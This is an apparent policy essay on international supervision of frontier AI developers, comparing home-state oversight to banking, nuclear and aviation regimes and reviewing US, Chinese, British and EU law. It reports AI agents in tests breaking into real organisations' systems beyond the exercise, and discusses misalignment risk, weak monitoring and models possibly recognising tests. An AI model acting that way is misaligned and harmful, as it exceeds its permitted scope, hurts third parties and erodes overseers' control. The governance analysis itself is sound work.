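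Most of the evidence would be in the developer's records. A tribunal could infer what American officials knew, as the ICJ did with Albania, but somebody must first discover the intrusion. Two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the intrusion only because the company looked for it and told them.

Norway would also have to prove that better regulation would have prevented the loss. Suppose a developer's tests have a 10% chance of causing such an accident in a given year, and mandatory checks would reduce it to 4%. If an accident happens without the checks, the chance that they would have prevented it is (10 − 4) ÷ 10, or 60%. That is more likely than not, but it might not satisfy the ICJ, which demanded a sufficient degree of certainty in the Srebrenica case. In 2022 the Court eased the claimant's burden by making Uganda prove that its failures had not caused particular injuries in the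 Congo, but Uganda had been the occupying power there.

Causation would still be easier to prove here than for climate change, because there is supporting evidence from the company that did the damage, which claimants seldom get. Anthropic wrote that checking internet connections before the tests and monitoring them live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

If Norway won, it could seek compensation for repairs and lost business. It could also ask for a ruling that the United States had broken the law, and for assurances that the breach would not happen again. A government worried about the next model might value those assurances more than the money.

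The company would have a more direct claim against the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the obstacles to such a claim. The parties may disagree about which country's courts should hear the case and whose law applies, several firms may have contributed to the system, and the system may be too opaque for a victim to prove negligence. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not proceed. Hugging Face responded to the intrusion into its own systems by working with OpenAI on repairs, according to Slabe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would make such claims easier by holding frontier developers liable without proof of negligence, as the law does with people who keep wild animals.

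A large developer could pay for an intrusion of this size, so its home state's liability would add little, but a catastrophe could exceed any company's resources. Tran looks for models in nuclear power, where operators are liable without fault and the state may back private insurers, and in public funds for people injured by vaccines. Under both models, taxpayers may have to cover a private company's risks. The public benefits of vaccination and electricity help to justify that expense, but the case is less obvious for a commercial AI product. Insurance also works best when insurers can identify the victims and measure the losses, as they could after a break-in at a software company but not after a pandemic.

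Tran proposes no specific institution, because rivalry between governments makes a binding agreement unlikely. But a home state could require its own developers to carry insurance that covers victims abroad on the same terms as victims at home without such an agreement.

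## What a home supervisor of an AI developer would have to do

Due diligence requires a state to supervise dangerous industries but lets it choose how. The Basel Committee was more specific about banks. It listed the ways a bank operates abroad and the ways it can get into trouble, and decided which authority was better placed to act in each combination. The same method works reasonably well for developer D, which has its managers in state A, its users in state B and rented servers in state C.

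### Who would supervise what

D can offer a model abroad by running it on servers in A and letting customers in B connect over the internet. It can also put a copy on servers in C that it or a cloud company operates. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without D.

Serving foreign users from servers in the developer's home state is most like running a bank branch abroad, because the foreign business has no separate existence. Hosting the model abroad is closer to running a subsidiary, since the host state has machines and staff within its reach. Publishing the model's weights is only loosely comparable to a joint venture, because a joint venture has a few owners, whereas a published model may soon have thousands of users and nobody in charge.

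Just as a bank supervisor asks about solvency and liquidity, an AI developer's home supervisor would ask what the developer's models could do with their safeguards off, whether a thief could copy the weights, what customers use the models for, and how quickly the developer could detect, stop and report an accident.

| | Access from home servers | Hosting abroad | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
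| **Dangerous capabilities** | Mainly home, which can examine the model before release and question the people who trained it. Hosts can test only the version on sale, unless D gives them more. | Mainly home, because a copy has the same capabilities wherever it runs. The host should find out whether local firms have trained their copy further. | Home before publication. **Neither afterwards:** any state can test the model, but none can stop users from removing its safeguards. |
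| **Security of the weights** | Home, where the machines and staff are. | Joint. The host can inspect the site; home can forbid D to send weights to a site it considers unsafe. | **Neither.** D has given the weights away. |
| **Misuse by customers** | Joint. Home can make D watch for misuse and close accounts; the host can investigate and prosecute the customer. | Mainly host, if a local firm signs up the customers and keeps the records. Home decides which safeguards D must build in. | **Neither** can monitor use, because nobody keeps central records. The host can prosecute a user whom its police happen to catch. |
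| **Incident response** | Mainly home, which can order D to withdraw the model everywhere at once. The host reports what it sees and helps the victims. | Joint. The host can have the machines switched off; home can reach the engineers who know what went wrong. | **Neither** can recall the copies. Each state can only protect its own people and computers. |

The home state would do a larger share of the supervision than it does for banks under the Basel Concordat. A bank subsidiary's liquidity depends on the local money market, which the host state knows best, but a model that can help design a pathogen in one country can do so in another. Host states can contribute most on misuse, because their police can question suspects and search homes.

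Switching off a model may need as much coordination as closing a bank like Herstatt. If the home state ordered a developer to withdraw a model that hospitals in another country relied on, that country would want some warning. The home state might not have time to give much, so the two governments should agree in advance on who will contact whom.

### Models that stay inside the company

The table omits models that D does not offer to anyone. A developer normally uses a new model itself before selling it, and may never sell it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both products and unreleased models up to 15 July. On that date, the company's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally. Anthropic also considered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For the kinds of misalignment it thought most likely, it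 judged a catastrophe more likely to come from its own use of the models than from customers' use.

B could suffer from an internal model even if D did no business there, whereas a host has much less to fear from a foreign bank with no office in its territory. The model might break into computers in B, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, or somebody might steal it. Until one of these happened, B would have nothing to test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that internal models could help to build their successors with less and less human oversight while remaining invisible to outside regulators.

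A British parliamentary committee recently found that a host state can see little of an AI developer's work. METR had assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had removed parts of the published assessment. When the committee asked for the full text, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that leaving them out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something did not justify withholding it from a committee.

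Byrne is right about that. Bank supervisors routinely exchange confidential information, but they do so with other supervisors, who have legal duties of secrecy and know how to assess a loan file. Anthropic's worry about giving its research secrets to a committee of politicians therefore has some basis. In banking, the home authority would already have the full document and could tell the host authority whatever affected the host's country, but no American authority has that role for Anthropic.

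Pausing the release of a dangerous model protects the public from misuse by customers, but if the company keeps using the model, foreign governments still have no way to examine it. In a written question, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Conservative MP asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister replied only that the two governments engage regularly on AI.

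A's supervisor would therefore have to begin before D first uses a model internally. It would need to know about every model D has trained, run its own tests, and see records of what the models do inside the company. It would also have to warn B of a serious weakness in a model that nobody in B can buy.

A supervisor would have good reason not to depend on a company's own rules, because the company may well need to keep them flexible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy contains nothing binding on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

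### Weights that anyone can download

Once D publishes a model's weights, A has no more control over the model than B has. The supervisor can influence the model only before publication, so its tests have to be much more reliable than its tests of a model that D could withdraw.

Suppose the tests have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous flaw that would do 10 units of damage a month while the model is in use. If D sells access from its own servers, notices the flaw after a month and withdraws the model, the expected damage is 5% × 10 × 1 = 0.5. If D publishes the weights and people use them for 24 months before moving to something better, the expected damage is 5% × 10 × 24 = 12. To bring this back down to 0.5, the chance of missing the flaw would have to fall to about 0.2%, which no developer could honestly promise today.

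The supervisor would also have to test the model as its worst users would modify it, with the safeguards removed and extra training on dangerous material. It might require D to sell access from its own servers for some months first, and allow open publication only if no serious problems emerged. This would delay open publication without banning it. The trial might miss some misuse, however, because customers of a monitored service may behave better than people who know that nobody is watching.

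Published weights have an advantage for host states, which need nobody's permission to examine them. Government testing institutes from several countries used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, in their first joint exercise in 2024. B could also run such a model on its own servers without depending on D or on A's goodwill. A government that distrusts A might reasonably prefer this to a closed model that it cannot inspect. Published weights become a worse option for host states as models become more capable, because B may then discover a danger that no state can remove.

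### What would replace the accounts and the capital ratio

Consolidated supervision starts from the audited accounts of the whole banking group, which accountants prepare under common rules. The equivalent for D would be a complete register of its models, including those in training or internal use. It would record where each copy was, who could use it, the test results and anything that had gone wrong. A supervisor who saw only D's products would miss the models D had not released, just as a bank supervisor who read only the parent bank's accounts would miss the subsidiaries.

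Anthropic's risk report is a step towards such a register. It presents an argument as numbered claims with evidence for each, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Engineers call this kind of document a safety case, and Kierans and colleagues trace its use to nuclear power and other dangerous industries. But Anthropic chose the claims itself, and readers have no common standard for comparing its answers with OpenAI's.

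It is much harder to find an AI equivalent of the capital ratio. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure, and the European Union already uses it. Kierans and colleagues explain that EU law presumes a model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is useful for deciding whom to supervise, but training computation is a poor measure of safety, just as total assets are a poor measure of a bank's soundness.

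A bank's capital protects depositors from unforeseen losses. D's equivalent might be to make a model's safeguards stronger than its test results suggest is necessary, so that they would still hold if the tests had underestimated the model. To set a minimum margin, a supervisor would have to measure the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards on the same scale, and no such scale exists.

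Anthropic's attempt to measure how much AI speeds up its research illustrates the difficulty. In August it told the public that AI had sped up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed more uncertainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

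If such an estimate could be wrong by 10% either way, the true value behind a figure of 1.97 could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Bank ratios are somewhat uncertain too, but accounting rules limit a bank's discretion in calculating them. An AI supervisor would do better to treat any such number as a reason to ask questions, and to start asking well before the number reaches the limit.

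### What METR could confirm

METR's reviews of several parts of Anthropic's reports give a fair idea of what an outsider can establish. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and to the training meant to give models the right aims.

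They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and whether the public version of the company's report gave a fair impression of the internal one. It could not establish that the evidence was complete, because its reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but if a company did veto a review, outsiders might never hear of it.

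METR had far more access for its next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI in the research. METR was free to publish these conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on material that Anthropic had removed. The conclusions did depend on such material, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

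Amodei wants every frontier developer to accept "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees, and has compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

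Gyges is right that a bank examiner would be weak if the bank could send it away. But he goes too far in treating METR's arrangement with Anthropic as worthless, because METR publicly contradicted the company on important points. Preparing for METR's visit was also useful, because in August, while collecting records for it, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its July search for intrusions had missed. One of them contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, earlier than any the company had disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

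### What government institutes can test

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, and developers sometimes give it access that the public doesn't get. For one test, it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking in the company's general-release models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

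A supervisor needs to know what a thief could get out of a model, and testing the model without its safeguards shows this. Removing the safeguards also makes the tests dangerous, and Britain would have to answer for them as its own acts.

An institute can learn a good deal about a model's capabilities by testing the finished model. It will not learn how well D guards the weights or what D's employees use the model for, and it cannot test a model that D withholds. When the British institute examines an American model, it also does so as an agency of a host state and depends on the developer's consent.

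An international network of such institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU, but not China, as members. The members compare methods and run joint tests, which should help an official in B to interpret results from A. But they do not supervise particular companies, and no member committed to telling the others what it had learned about one. The British and American institutes came closer to a supervisory college late that year, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

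### Could the home states do this work now?

The Basel Committee's 1992 test was whether a home authority could, in practice, obtain information on a bank's worldwide business, check it and stop the bank from acting. None of the three governments below could do all of this for a frontier developer in late 2026.

The United States can stop a model, as it did with Fable 5, but it had to use export-control rules, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. Its federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and has tested models by agreement with their developers.

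California's law provides some of the missing information. It requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the office summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers models used only inside the company. But the companies write the summaries, and the law does not give the office inspectors to check them. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

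Congress may replace these state laws before it has built anything better. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would go further and fill the largest gap in American AI law by letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

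But the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If Congress removed the state duties and gave a federal agency too few staff to make up for the loss, the United States would know less about its AI developers than it does now.

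Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Anthropic circulated its own bill, which critics thought would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei (2026) has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

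**China** has stronger power over what reaches its own public. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. But the rules are largely about what Chinese users will read. They do not apply to models that are not offered to the public in mainland China, such as those a developer uses only internally or sells only abroad. Similarly, Luxembourg's supervisor left BCCI's group unexamined because the bank did no banking in Luxembourg.

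The United States and China, the two main home states, have little to do with each other's supervision. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at the end of September, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but the White House took steps that same month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If both governments use it, the hotline will be AI's closest equivalent to the Concordat's duty to warn.

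**Britain** has an experienced testing institute but relies on companies' cooperation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a parliamentary committee asked the government what duty there was to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Another committee planned to ask AI developers whether testing before release should be compulsory (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

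Britain is mostly a host state, but Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company is in California. The 1992 standards deal with the same situation in banking by taking into account both the bank's supervisor and the group's. Britain could examine the laboratory and the United States the group, but each might leave the testing of a particular model to the other unless they agreed who would do it.

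### When the state is also a customer, a promoter or an opponent

Other states could not rely on even a capable supervisor if its government had reasons to go easy on a developer or to punish it. Nuclear law separates regulators from promoters mainly to prevent leniency, and leniency is an obvious danger in the United States. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when six companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

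Britain had a smaller problem of this kind. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, was chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, when he took a senior post at Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Parliament that officials had first decided he could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company. Clifford resigned as chair days after the news became public. ARIA does not supervise anyone, but an AI supervisor would recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom would have worked for the companies or hope to.

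A long dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raises the opposite worry. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

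The government maintains that the designation was lawful and rested on national security. Its argument is serious, because an army cannot easily depend on a supplier that might forbid a lawful operation or alter the software in use, and elected governments are supposed to decide what their armed forces do. Anthropic can answer that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without treating an American company as a security threat for refusing its terms.

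The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one designation in March and again in August, when it found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Pentagon continued to class Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the August ruling (OECD, *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling*, 2026).

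Whoever is right about the contract, the government in that dispute would also have to judge whether Anthropic's models were safe. The order to suspend Fable 5 came about three months after the designation and also cited national security. The two may have been unconnected, but a foreign government had no good way of telling. It would also doubt that a model was safe if American officials cleared it while their own army depended on it. A developer that was fighting its government in court would have less reason to report an accident voluntarily.

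D's supervisor would therefore need to be separate from the departments that buy AI or promote it, with a head whom ministers could not dismiss over a single decision. When it stopped a model, it should give its safety reasons in writing and let experts from other governments read them, in confidence if necessary. Judges would also have to be willing to examine those reasons, which they may be reluctant to do once a minister has invoked national security.

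## How other states could hold the home state to its task

State B, which has D's users but no authority over D's managers, could make A explain its supervision to other governments, as states with nuclear plants do. It could also keep D's models out until A supervised D properly, as the United States does with foreign banks. Governments have started to collect reports on AI, and the European Union can now bar a foreign model from its market, but both efforts deal mainly with companies and require very little of the states where those companies are based.

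### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how organisations carry out those actions. It covers subjects including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to promise a report.

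According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and it must complete the questionnaire again every year. The OECD publishes the reports but does not vouch for them. Being on the OECD's list is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

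Annual reports suit a fast-moving industry better than the three-year nuclear cycle, and anyone can read them. But the home state has almost no part in the process. A company is eligible only if it is based in a jurisdiction that meets the OECD's conditions. After that, no government has to say whether it checked the company's report, and other governments have no right to an answer if they ask.

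In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework for small and medium-sized companies, which more than 50 companies had pledged to complete. The OECD (2026) said the change extended the framework beyond large developers to the many firms that build on or use their models. This may spread good habits, but B would learn more from one verified report on the most capable model than from fifty reports by small firms.

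The framework would be much more useful to host states if A added a page to D's report stating which answers A's officials had verified and how. If A had to write that it had no power to verify any of them, B would at least know that A had not verified them.

### State reports under the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024) requires governments themselves to report within two years of joining the treaty, and periodically after that. The parties will meet in a conference that decides the format of the reports and can recommend how to apply the treaty. Each party must also have an independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job.

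The treaty is weaker on private companies. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to them or take other measures. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. Before the treaty was adopted, a committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. It hoped that reporting and peer pressure would bring improvement over time.

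The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which AI agents broke into another company's computers and took private data would arguably fall within that exception. It is less clear whether a model that only D's own staff use counts as "made available for use".

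A federal state may also make a reservation for matters that its constitution leaves to its constituent states. The federal government then has to tell those states about the treaty and encourage them to act. Much of American law on frontier developers comes from California and New York, so Washington might not have to report on the rules that matter most.

No government has to report anything yet, because the Council of Europe's AI convention has not taken effect. By late October 2026 twenty countries and the EU had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's first party, but the treaty needs five ratifications, at least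 three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a waiting period of about three months. It therefore cannot take effect before February 2027, and the first reports would not be due before 2029.

In its declaration on private companies, the EU promises to apply the principles, through its AI Act, to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the European Union. This also suggests that its report will cover its work as a host. If the United States made a similar declaration, its report could cover the models that Americans use but omit US supervision of what American developers sell abroad.

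### What a national report would contain

A report that helped another state would have to describe the home state's work in that role. It could follow the order of the nuclear convention, covering the law first, then the regulator, then what the regulator made the companies do. Some of the information could be public, some shared only with foreign supervisors, and some kept within the home state.

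| Subject | Public report | Foreign supervisors, in confidence | A keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | The laws, and whether officials can stop a model that D uses only internally | Unpublished orders to developers | Instructions to intelligence agencies |
| **Supervisor** | Budget, number of technical staff, and who can dismiss its head | Skills it lacks | Personal files |
| **Models** | How many developers and models it covers, including unreleased ones | What each model could do without its safeguards | Weights, training methods, and the exact prompts that produced dangerous answers |
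| **Security** | The required standard and the number of inspections | Which developers fell short | Unrepaired weaknesses and site plans |
| **Accidents** | Number, type, and time from discovery to report | An account of each, with any victims abroad | Material from criminal investigations still under way |
| **Military use** | Which safety rules do not apply to it | Who checks those models instead | Nearly everything else |

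An honest reviewer would have little use for most of the secrets in the last column. B needs to know that testers got working instructions for a pathogen out of a model, and whether D fixed the problem, but it doesn't need the instructions. The middle column would cause more argument, because a list of what each model can do is valuable to a competitor. Anthropic's refusal to the British parliamentary committee suggests that developers would probably accept this exchange only between supervisors with a legal duty of secrecy.

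National security is the most likely excuse for an empty report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and security rules out of its survey because governments often do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Readers of a national report would have the same problem unless the report had to list what it left out. For instance, the home state could write that it was withholding test results for two models on security grounds, and reviewers could ask why if the number rose to nine the following year.

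### Reviewing two or three states

Nuclear peer review has about a hundred parties, about a third of which run reactors. An AI agreement would have only a handful of home states, so if its parties split into groups of fourteen, most groups would have no developer to discuss. The parties would do better to appoint one panel for each home state and let all the host states send it questions.

This imbalance could make reviews more rigorous. Unlike most nuclear reviewers, officials from a country with no frontier developer need not fear the same treatment in return. They also have more reason to press for an answer, since their country bears the risk. With only two or three reports to read, reviewers could also examine each one much more thoroughly.

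Other states might not know enough to hold the home state to its task. Few governments have people who can judge a test of a frontier model, and those people often depend on developers for access. If Britain's AI Security Institute harshly criticised American supervision, it could find it harder to get access to the next American model. American and Chinese experts are the best qualified to question each other, but each government would suspect the other of spying. Trager, Harack and colleagues warned in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to developers' technology.

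The home states might also object that they would do all the explaining. Hosts could report too, on the data centres in their territory, the criminals they had caught misusing models, and how they had acted on warnings from home states. C, which rents servers to D, would have a lot to report. But this would make the exchange only slightly more equal, and the United States and China could still decline to attend.

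Requiring consensus would be a worse problem here than in nuclear review, because the main purpose would be to examine A and one or two others. If A had to agree to every finding about itself, the review would produce very little. The panel should be able to publish a finding over A's objection, with A's reply beside it.

Host states could therefore learn much from peer review that they don't know now, provided the home states took part. The home states' main reason to take part would be that something they wanted depended on it.

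### Certifying countries instead of companies

In aviation, reviews of a state's safety oversight already affect its airlines' access to foreign markets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its own airlines and publishes the results. The American aviation regulator separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can bar airlines from operating in the United States if their home country falls short. China and the EU have related policies. The countries with the largest markets impose the penalties, so ICAO does not have to.

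Trager and eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, proposed something similar for civilian AI. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions rather than firms or projects. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also deny those jurisdictions specialised chips.

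Under this scheme A's own regulator would deal with D, and the international body would check the regulator. The Basel Committee made a similar choice in its 1992 standards. Trager and colleagues thought the arrangement would be more acceptable to states with leading developers, since foreign inspectors would not have to enter the laboratories. It would also be quicker, because a national regulator can respond at once to a violation. A poorer country could ask the international body to monitor firms on its behalf.

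Governments usually leave sanctions to each other because each wants another to bear the cost. Under the proposed scheme, a state could lose its own certificate unless its laws barred products from uncertified jurisdictions. A member that admitted a favoured supplier from such a jurisdiction would therefore put its own exports at risk. Trager and colleagues also cite research on treaties in general, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

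The ban on goods is much too broad. Programmers, designers, accountants and factories now use AI, so almost any import could have AI somewhere in its supply chain. Customs officers can tell which airline owns a plane, but not which AI model helped to design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues recognised part of the problem, noting that certified and uncertified digital products can be hard to tell apart and suggesting ways to mark them. A narrower ban, on direct access to the models themselves, would be somewhat weaker but far easier to apply.

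A certificate would also be only as reliable as the audit behind it. In banking, good supervision grades were not associated with safer banks. The Financial Action Task Force, another model for the proposal, examines both a country's rules against money laundering and whether officials carry them out. An auditor of AI regulation would have to do the same, for instance by asking to see the last model that the regulator delayed.

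A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), also starts from national regulation but gives more of the work to an international body. Its International AI Agency would conduct monitoring and inspections as well as develop standards. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which might give countries without developers a reason to join. Inspectors who could visit D would depend less on A's account of itself, but their visits would revive the fear of industrial espionage that led Trager and colleagues to keep inspection in national hands.

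### The EU's powers over foreign models

The European Union can already impose on a company much of what a certification scheme would impose on a country. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks and loss of human control.

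The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its availability. It can require safeguards when its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.

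The AI Office has a small staff for the job. Forty of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel could be especially useful because an employee in California can use it to tell the office about a model it does not know exists.

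In August, the Commission first sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation in the EU. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings might begin that month or be delayed until January.

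The companies' best defence is that the accidents happened during research, which the Act exempts. The Commission says a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on a market, and sees no consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. The Commission has the better argument on policy, since a test in which a model breaks into a real company is no longer only research. The law is less certain, and a court may have to decide the question.

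Even a clear power to withdraw a model might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had shut one model down and moved to another. He would ask how regulators could prevent the next accident, for example by restricting a model's internet access until the developer had solved the problem.

### Whether the inquiries judge the home state

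The Commission's inquiries cover the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether the United States supervises them adequately. Nor does the AI Act make access to the EU market depend on that supervision. The Commission could end its inquiries if both companies corrected their testing, even if American law did not change. The companies would still owe the EU the same duties if the United States created an excellent supervisor.

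The EU has chosen to supervise the foreign company's local business itself, as the 1992 banking standards allowed. It thereby avoids passing judgement on an ally and gets results sooner than it would by waiting for Congress. But a few dozen officials in Brussels must do work that the home state could do better, and countries with smaller markets cannot expect developers to answer their questions as readily.

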